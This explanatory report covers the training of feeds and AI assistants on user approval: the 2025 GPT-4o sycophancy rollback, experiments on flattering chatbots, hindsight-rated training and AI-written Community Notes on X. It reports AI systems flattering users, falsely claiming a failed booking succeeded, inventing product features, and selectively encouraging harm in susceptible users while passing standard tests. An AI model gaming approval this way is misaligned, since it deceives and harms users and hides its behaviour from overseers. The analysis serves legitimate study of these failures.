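The interview clearly helped, though modestly, and the second group's results show that the gain didn't come merely from having another try. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more liked post and one fewer disliked.

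An earlier version of the interview had failed to produce better feeds: 40% of people preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred their first one. It had collected more preferences but hadn't found out which ones mattered. One person wanted positive posts that would help them grow, but the interview drifted into how high-fashion ateliers work, and they preferred the feed from their own short description. The researchers then added the importance ratings. Too much detail was still a problem in the main study, where some people found the interview feed repetitive or found that their many conditions left too few good posts to choose from.

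The interview also influenced the participants. Those interviewed rated the posts in their first feed lower than the other group did, probably because they had thought harder about what they wanted. Many adopted the model's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them, so some of the preferences may have come from the model. A company that ran such interviews could steer people toward content that suited its business. The study also measured only first impressions, not whether people would still like these feeds a month later.

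### Asking people while they scroll

Many users never open a settings page, and they are unlikely to start an interview that takes several minutes. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead describes a browser extension that asks brief questions as people watch YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension might suggest a preference for avoiding such clips. It removes unwanted videos and inserts wanted ones. Because YouTube's system learns from behavior, the extension also converts stated preferences into simulated signs of interest, which it sends to YouTube to change its recommendations.

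In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who got these prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. Those who had to start refinements themselves averaged 0.14, or about one refinement in the whole group. Videos that people had said they wanted made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feeds and 20.3% of the other group's. The trial was tiny, and its participants had agreed to install an experimental extension, but the difference in how often the groups refined their preferences is large enough to support the workshop's finding on prompts. The software did most of the extra work.

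Companies have begun to try similar ideas. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product* reports that in March 2026 Bluesky launched Attie, a separate app in which people describe the posts they want and an AI system builds the feed. Attie runs on Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*, whose headline describes the platform's users as "not keen". In September, Attie was still in testing and people couldn't reach it from the main Bluesky app, so it could help only those who already wanted a custom feed enough to look for one. El Malki and colleagues describe the major platforms as only beginning to experiment with language models for this purpose in their main products, and cite cost, speed and safety as obstacles. Speed was also a problem for Popowski and colleagues, whose system took several minutes to rate the posts for a single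 feed.

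## The GPT-4o update that was trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes its answers instead of selecting existing posts, but its developer still has to decide which human reactions count as success. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because the model had begun to flatter users.

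### How human judgments become a reward signal

A chat model starts out as a program that predicts text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on examples of good responses, has it write responses to many prompts, and rates those responses. Further training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

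A reward signal is a score that the model learns to increase during training. OpenAI combines several such signals, reflecting, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. Each has a weight, much as each prediction does in a feed's value model. Changing a weight in a feed only reorders existing posts, whereas changing one in training alters the model itself and therefore its answers to everyone, including people who never rate anything.

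Developers have mostly relied on paid annotators for these judgments. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gives three reasons why users' own ratings are attractive: they are free, they fit the company's commercial interests, and they could help a model adapt to individual people.

A thumbs-up resembles a like in that it takes a second, only some users give one, and it mostly records how the answer felt at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate the advice months before finding out whether it was good. People also often ask about things they don't know, so they are poor judges of whether the answer is right. A thumbs-up is better than a like in one way: other users can't see it, so nobody gives one to be polite to a friend.

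### The tests before the release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the company's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried them on some users. Four employees said users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

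The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, also looked good. None of the ones OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

OpenAI says that some of the staff who judge a model's tone by talking to it felt the behavior was "slightly off", but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were told that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI had a warning from people with relevant experience and chose to release the update because the users who had tried it liked it. Facebook had made a similar choice about its "bad for the world" penalty.

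### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including that the model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

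Late on Sunday, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

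Oddly, users in the live test liked a model that the public ridiculed. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the number of people who complained. People can also enjoy a compliment in one answer and be irritated by it in the twentieth. If so, flattery is like clickbait, which hurt activity on Facebook only in the long run. But OpenAI withdrew the update before anyone could see whether people would use ChatGPT less, and the only reported result on return visits was favorable, so the case doesn't show that flattery is bad for retention.

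### How much the ratings explain

In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI says the update combined the ratings with other changes, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.30 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and each of three changes favors the flattering answer by 0.12. The candid answer still leads by 0.18 with one change and by 0.06 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, a reversal the company would miss if it tested each change separately.

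OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment" and says only that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ on whether using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new. In April, the company said it already used them to shape its models, but in May it called them an additional reward signal. It may previously have used the ratings less directly, but it doesn't explain the difference.

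*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People involved in the training said it was a large part of why GPT-4o did so well with users, though early versions trained heavily on such signals hadn't improved much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

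The model was also sycophantic before the April update. OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. In its public account, OpenAI nevertheless described the restored version as having "more balanced responses".

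The ratings therefore probably strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had. Measuring how much they added would require training the same model with and without them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison, and outsiders can't do one without the company's model and data. The case is better evidence about testing, because users preferred the new version and returned to it more often, yet the company regretted it within a weekend.

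### Do people return to an assistant that flatters them?

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of flattery from those of an update's other changes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and models did so 48% more often. Models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

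The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, since 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a relative increase over the forum's 0% can't be calculated. On the advice questions, that would mean models approved about 87% of the time, counting only answers that took a clear side. For a typical model, those were 885 of the 3,027 advice answers. The researchers also ran the comparison with the other answers included, and report that models still endorsed users' actions far more than people did.

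They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined having done something the Reddit forum had condemned, and read a response that defended or criticized them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were on a seven-point scale when the response took their side.

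| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the response as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would ask again about similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people's willingness to return rose by 13%, which implies an increase from about 4.7 to 5.3. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to how people judged the conflict. Telling people that the response came from an AI made them trust it less, but the response influenced them just as much. The flattering responses mentioned the other person less often, which may be why people were less inclined to apologize.

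These results support the idea that approval ratings reward flattery, but the size of the effect depends on what flattery is compared with. For their 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial products do. The other was much harsher than any company would want, so some of the difference may come from people disliking a chatbot told to condemn them. An assistant that asked about the other person's side might lose fewer users, or none. The researchers had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral responses as approval.

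The experiments also recorded only what people said they would do, right after one conversation. OpenAI's live test recorded actual return visits, but HH differed from the other versions in many ways besides flattery, and nobody has published the numbers. Each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, so it is reasonable to think that flattery brings some people back in the short run, but neither shows what happens after a few months.

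### Training that learns whom to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues simulated the same kind of training and found worse behavior than flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. In each round they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

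The experiments covered four kinds of conversation in which an honest answer might earn a poor rating. In one, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In the other two, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the risks when someone was considering a dangerous act.

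At first the researchers assumed every user would reward such answers. They then made only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible and gave the model a short description of each user. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% and gave everyone else suitable advice.

The arithmetic explains why. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 98% approve only of sound advice.

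| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 98% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 2% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible, sound advice for the rest | 100% |

Only the last strategy gets the highest reward. In a launch test, approval would rise from 98% to 100%, and the company would have no reason to look further. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either, since the manipulative models often did no worse on them than before training. The models from the 2% experiment scored the same as the original.

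Attempts to prevent the problem worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before each training round stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

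The study used only simulated users, and the researchers instructed users to reward bad answers. It shows that a model can find such users if they exist and leave clues, but it doesn't measure how common they are. A commercial assistant may have many clues because it can remember earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

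The GPT-4o case has since shown that user ratings can push a widely used product in the direction the simulations predicted. However, the model flattered users generally, and neither OpenAI nor the newspaper reports that it had learned to single people out. The worst harm still seems to have fallen on a few users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and some began before the April update.

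OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 people. Many of them would have been unwell anyway. But even if ChatGPT had made all of them worse, and they had all pressed thumbs-down as a result, average approval would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest a milder but much more widespread effect, since their participants were ordinary adults and most traits, including personality, made little difference.

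### Which of OpenAI's promises it kept

Between them, OpenAI's two accounts promised around a dozen changes. The table covers those most closely related to user feedback and testing.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test models for sycophancy before release | OpenAI reported results for GPT-5, released in August 2025 |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Available by November 2025 |
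| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback | OpenAI said in August that it had changed how it used feedback, without details |
| Block a release over behavior problems even if live tests look good | No later release decision made public in these accounts shows the rule at work |
| Offer an optional early test to interested users | Not mentioned in OpenAI's August statement |

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default and was less validating. Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at recognizing mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Their findings are a useful outside check on how the model handles crises, but they don't show whether it praises bad business ideas.

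OpenAI and Anthropic both report progress on sycophancy. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of the companies' announcements, finds that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than its earlier Opus 4.1 on a set of tests called Petri. If Opus 4.1 had flattered users in 20% of test conversations, the newer models would do so in 3% to 6%. OpenAI reported a substantial improvement in GPT-5. The companies measured their own products, and both have released newer models since. Such scores are also less reassuring than they look, because the simulated models that manipulated 2% of users passed the standard tests too.

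### Time spent, return visits and growth

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks. OpenAI said it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it worked. The company also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

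Return visits are a better measure of an assistant than time spent, because a model judged on time would do better by dragging out a conversation than by solving the problem in one minute. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also provided some evidence against encouraging heavy use. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may use it more. The researchers suggested reminding people to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not pursue the idea for months, partly because some employees considered the study too small. OpenAI introduced the reminders with its August statement.

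But people return to flattering assistants as well as useful ones, so return visits don't show which kind an assistant is. HH had a good return rate, and Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side. OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, although some researchers objected, and by April 2025 return rates were an important measure of success. In October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal is consistent with the August statement, which rejected time spent as the measure of success but kept retention.

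Growth remained important to OpenAI in 2026. Early that year, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*. That figure doesn't show which measures OpenAI uses to choose between model versions, or whether thumbs-up ratings still contribute to the reward.

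Some users also wanted the flattering model back. They had already persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o once. When the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, they protested again, partly because they found its replacement cold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it was still about 800,000 people.

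## Training assistants on later judgment and on agreement across groups

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows the risk of training an assistant on instant approval. A developer could instead ask people to judge advice after they have seen its results, or reward answers that people with opposing views both accept. Researchers have tried both approaches with language models, and X already uses a model trained on what Community Notes contributors found helpful.

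### Rating advice after its outcome

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by making the user too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which works in four steps:

1. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision.
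2. A language model simulates what happens as a result.
3. A rater sees the outcome and picks the better of two such interactions.
4. Training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

They tested it mainly in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of features for three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,000 scored 0.67. The researchers called this score true utility.

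Another language model played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71 because the chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was higher, at 0.18.

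The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot on a five-point scale right after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
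|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these two chatbots by thumbs-up ratings would have called it a tie, or picked the worse one.

### How far a simulated outcome can replace a real one

The shop is an easy case because the product table already recorded whether the television had 8K resolution, so the simulator mostly had to reveal a fact the researchers knew. Researchers have no such table for someone who asks whether to leave a job.

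Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still be useful if it doesn't base its predictions on what the assistant said. The assistant then can't improve the simulated outcome by misleading the user. When they used the small assistant's own model as the simulator, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

This removes a reason to deceive, but the assistant still learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that confronting a friend usually repairs the friendship, training will favor advice to confront friends. In a personal conflict, the simulator may also have only the user's account of the other person, so it could repeat the user's bias.

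Outcomes also take time to appear. The paper includes a proof that seeing more of the future makes a comparison between two pieces of advice more accurate. If each step after the advice is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and each counts for 90% as much as the one before, the error from stopping after N steps is at most:

0.9^(N+1) ÷ (1 − 0.9)

With no hindsight, the error can be as large as 9, out of a possible total of 10. This limit falls to about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after 30. These limits assume that the outcomes shown are accurate, but a simulator is likely to become less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

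People judging in hindsight can also miss lost opportunities. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that wrongly told them no product was suitable would have caused no visible regret. The researchers also trained a version with full information about the outcome, which would expose that mistake, but people rarely have that information in real life.

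A company could avoid simulation by asking real users a few weeks later. It would get fewer answers, and people who had followed bad advice might have stopped using the product. As far as Liang and colleagues knew in 2025, companies that trained advice chatbots on user feedback, such as Amazon with its shopping assistant Rufus, asked for it straight after the conversation. OpenAI has not explained its change to give long-term satisfaction more weight, so the change may or may not involve asking people later.

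### Statements that opposing groups endorse

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to write statements that a divided group could support. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the model, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants give their opinions on a social or political issue, the model drafts a group statement, and the participants criticize the draft so the model can revise it. The researchers trained a reward model on several rounds of human ratings and fine-tuned the system to maximize the group's approval.

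The study had 5,734 participants. Tessler and colleagues report that participants preferred the model's statements to ones written by human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, but sharing opinions alone did not have this effect.

The result is valuable partly because few researchers had tested how well language models help people deliberate, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out. But the comparison favored the model, which had been trained to win approval. A human mediator may also try to help people understand one another, and *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, argues that AI should support this human side of deliberation.

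Approval is a sensible goal for a statement of common ground, because a statement that the group rejects has failed. But people can approve of a factual correction and still be misinformed, so a developer who trains a model to write corrections has to ask how closely approval corresponds to accuracy.

### Computing a bridging reward for new text

Community Notes scores a note from the ratings it has received, but a model in training produces thousands of drafts that nobody has rated. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose predicting those ratings. Their reward model would estimate how different types of contributors would rate a draft. The reward would be the draft's expected note intercept, calculated from these estimates, which is the part of its approval that raters' viewpoint and leniency don't explain. They call this method reinforcement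 learning from community feedback.

Suppose 90% of raters are on one side, with a factor of +1, and 10% are on the other, with a factor of −1. If we ignore the penalties and differences in leniency, the bridging reward is the average of the two sides' approval rates.

| Draft | Approval at +1 | Approval at −1 | Average approval | Bridging reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
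| Correction citing a source both sides trust | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Vague remark that accounts differ | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Ordinary approval favors the blunt correction because it pleases the majority. The bridging reward ranks the better-sourced correction above the blunt one, as intended, but gives the highest score to the draft that corrects nothing. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize this score would settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and they suggest also rewarding drafts that try a new style or line of research.

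The prediction step needs data from people who disagree, and standard ways of collecting preferences may not supply it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that some preferences can't be learned at all through existing practices. This can happen when people choose between two answers that are alike in the respect they care about. If both answers to a question about family life assume that adult children should live alone, someone who disagrees can't show it by choosing between them. The researchers therefore released a dataset called Community Alignment to capture more varied preferences. They present the ability to represent different views as an intermediate step, and don't recommend that models follow every preference.

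### AI-written notes on X

Before X let AI systems write notes, *Supernotes* (2024) tested whether a model could combine several proposed notes into a better one. Recruited participants found the combined notes more helpful than the best existing ones and rated them higher on sources, clarity, coverage, context and tone. The Community Notes algorithm also gave the combined notes higher scores. But unlike participants in such a study, who read what they are given, contributors on X may ignore a note or see it too late.

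X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Outside developers can connect their own systems, which must pass automatic quality checks on 50 notes before contributors see any of their notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated and scores them the same way as notes written by people.

X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers have a hit rate of about 1.4% on notes with enough ratings to judge, which would allow about five notes a day under these rules. The limits give developers a strong reason to design their AI writers around the ratings, even if they never train a model on them.

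AI writers produced 5% to 10% of visible notes a day in an early Tow Center count reported by Columbia Journalism Review, and about half by May 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* complained that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers now had this power over the notes.

The largest AI writer on Community Notes is the Community Writer, built by the SpaceXAI team that runs Community Notes and described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that contributors rated helpful enough to show. It uses no private access to X and follows the same rules as other AI writers. But Community Notes was meant to keep the platform from deciding what gets corrected, and the platform's own software now drafts most of the visible corrections.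 Contributors can reject a draft, but the software determines which posts it addresses and which sources it cites.

The Community Writer uses contributors' ratings at almost every stage:

- A model picks the posts most likely to get a helpful note.
- Two versions of SpaceXAI's Grok model research the post and write drafts. One of them, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data.
- Other models reject drafts that contributors would probably dislike or that resemble recent failures.
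- After submission, a further model checks new ratings every minute and can delete a failing note after as few as three.

Miller and colleagues say that CN Grok learned from what people had previously found helpful, but they don't say whether its reward was the predicted intercept that Li and colleagues proposed. They compare the whole system with other writers, so their results don't show how much the extra training helped.

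Contributors' time is scarce because notes generally need at least ten ratings to appear, and the Community Writer's notes took up only 22% of all ratings. The number of helpful notes per day from all writers rose by 86% in the program's first year. People also cover posts that AI writers miss, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal. Another 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI note on those posts and felt no need to write another, but some of the posts may not have interested any human writer.

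### How contributors rate AI notes

The results of two outside studies seem to conflict on whether AI notes do better than human notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street Institute, counted 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months. X showed 13.1% of its notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes on the same posts.

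The difference comes largely from which notes each study compared. R Street included every human note, including the many about cryptocurrency spam, while AI writers mostly work on posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but their AI writer had to wait for users to flag them. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first, and human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes.

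R Street also reports that, among notes with a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of human notes. This comparison leaves out notes that the algorithm holds back because their support comes from one side, so it can't show whether AI notes are better at winning agreement across groups.

Li and Bakker's 108,169 individual ratings are more informative on this point. The table shows the average rating their statistical model implies for each group, on Community Notes' scale from 0 to 1.

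| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, though the difference was slight among right-leaning raters. The gap between left- and right-leaning raters' scores was about 0.03 for human notes and 0.11 for AI notes, so the AI notes were more divisive. This may be because they relied more on outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, which people on the right may trust less.

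The researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, to remove the advantage a note gets from arriving first. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Most people who rated both kinds on the same post gave them the same rating.

When ticking reasons for their ratings, contributors credited the AI notes with good sources more often than the human notes (58% to 51%) and called them biased or argumentative less often (15% to 22%). Critics were about equally likely to call either kind incorrect (24% for AI notes and 23% for human ones), so raters saw an advantage in sourcing and tone but not in accuracy. Critics also said more often that the AI notes weren't needed (37% to 26%), often because the model had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

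Since February 2026, X has let contributors suggest changes to some notes drafted by Grok, and the model decides whether to revise them. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analyzed 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision made them more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. But these collaborative notes reached the public less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them. A written objection gives a model more information than a low score does, because the contributor can explain what is wrong.

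### When the writer learns what raters approve

Most people who post on social media have never seen the model that ranks their posts, and if a post happens to exploit one of that model's errors, the only effect is that it moves up the list. An assistant in training, by contrast, writes new text, gets a score and changes what it writes next. If confident wording raises the score whether or not the claim is true, the assistant will learn to use it after enough attempts.

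People adapt to ranking too. European parties told Facebook that its algorithm had pushed them toward negative campaigning. But the parties took months to change, and each had its own reputation to protect, whereas a model can make thousands of attempts in a single training run.

Such a model could exploit two kinds of error. The reward model may wrongly predict that people will like a draft, but contributors can still reject it. This is a strength of X's program, which never publishes a note on a high predicted score alone. The contributors may also be wrong. Li and colleagues call the resulting risk "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that persuade both sides of something false. More capable models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making these errors harder to spot.

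The accuracy of past notes is limited evidence that AI-written notes will be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Allen and colleagues, who found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but those notes were written before X allowed AI writers. People who write a sober, well-sourced note have usually done some research, so notes that contributors approve tend to be accurate. A model can learn to write in that style without learning to do the research, which would weaken the link between approval and accuracy even if contributors rated as carefully as before.

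### Questions that agreement can't settle

Many questions people ask an assistant don't divide them politically. If someone asks why their program crashes, an answer that works is better than one that experts and beginners both find reasonable, and the developer can test the answer by running the program. Arithmetic problems and drug doses can also be checked directly, so approval across groups would add nothing and could reward a popular mistake.

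Personal questions may have no answer that is right for everyone. Whether to move closer to aging parents, for example, depends on what the user values, so approval from people with other values is mostly irrelevant. The user's own later judgment is better evidence, though imperfect, because people often come to like whatever they chose.

Agreement across groups is more useful when an assistant addresses many people about a disputed public matter, such as in a note or a summary of a debate. Even then, both camps may share a prejudice against a third group, and their agreement would still raise the score.

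### Mixed signals and separate checks

One reply to these objections is that a developer can combine several signals, such as cross-group approval, later satisfaction and a test of factual accuracy. The result depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose a persuasive false note scores 0.9 for cross-group approval and 0.3 for accuracy, while a dull true one scores 0.5 and 0.6. Averaging the two scores puts the false note ahead, by 0.60 to 0.55. If every note must first score at least 0.5 for accuracy, the false one is excluded however high its approval. OpenAI said that extra signals in its GPT-4o update weakened the one restraining flattery, which is a reason for caution about averaging.

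X's Community Writer uses a series of such checks, but most of them depend on the same contributors' ratings. The clearest exception, which applies only to posts with images or video, is a model that compares screenshots of the post and of the note's sources. It rejects the draft if, for example, a source doesn't contain the photo it supposedly explains. Li and colleagues suggest also helping the raters, by having one AI system argue against a note's claims and another defend them before people vote.

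A developer can also keep one measure out of training and use it only to check the result. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction kept rising during training on immediate ratings while true utility fell, so anyone who saw only satisfaction would have thought the model was improving. The check also has to stay separate from the choice of which version to release, because a developer who tries 50 versions and releases the one that scores best on it has started to optimize for that measure too.

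Fact-checkers could examine a random sample of published AI-written notes each month without passing their verdicts to the people training the model. By the usual rules of thumb, they would need about 750 notes from each of two periods to detect a rise in the share of inaccurate notes from 3% to 6%. The Community Writer produced helpful notes for about 3,600 posts in four weeks of June 2026, so each sample would be about a fifth of its monthly output. Miller and colleagues report how often contributors found its notes helpful and how many people saw them, but they don't report a separate check of whether the notes were true.
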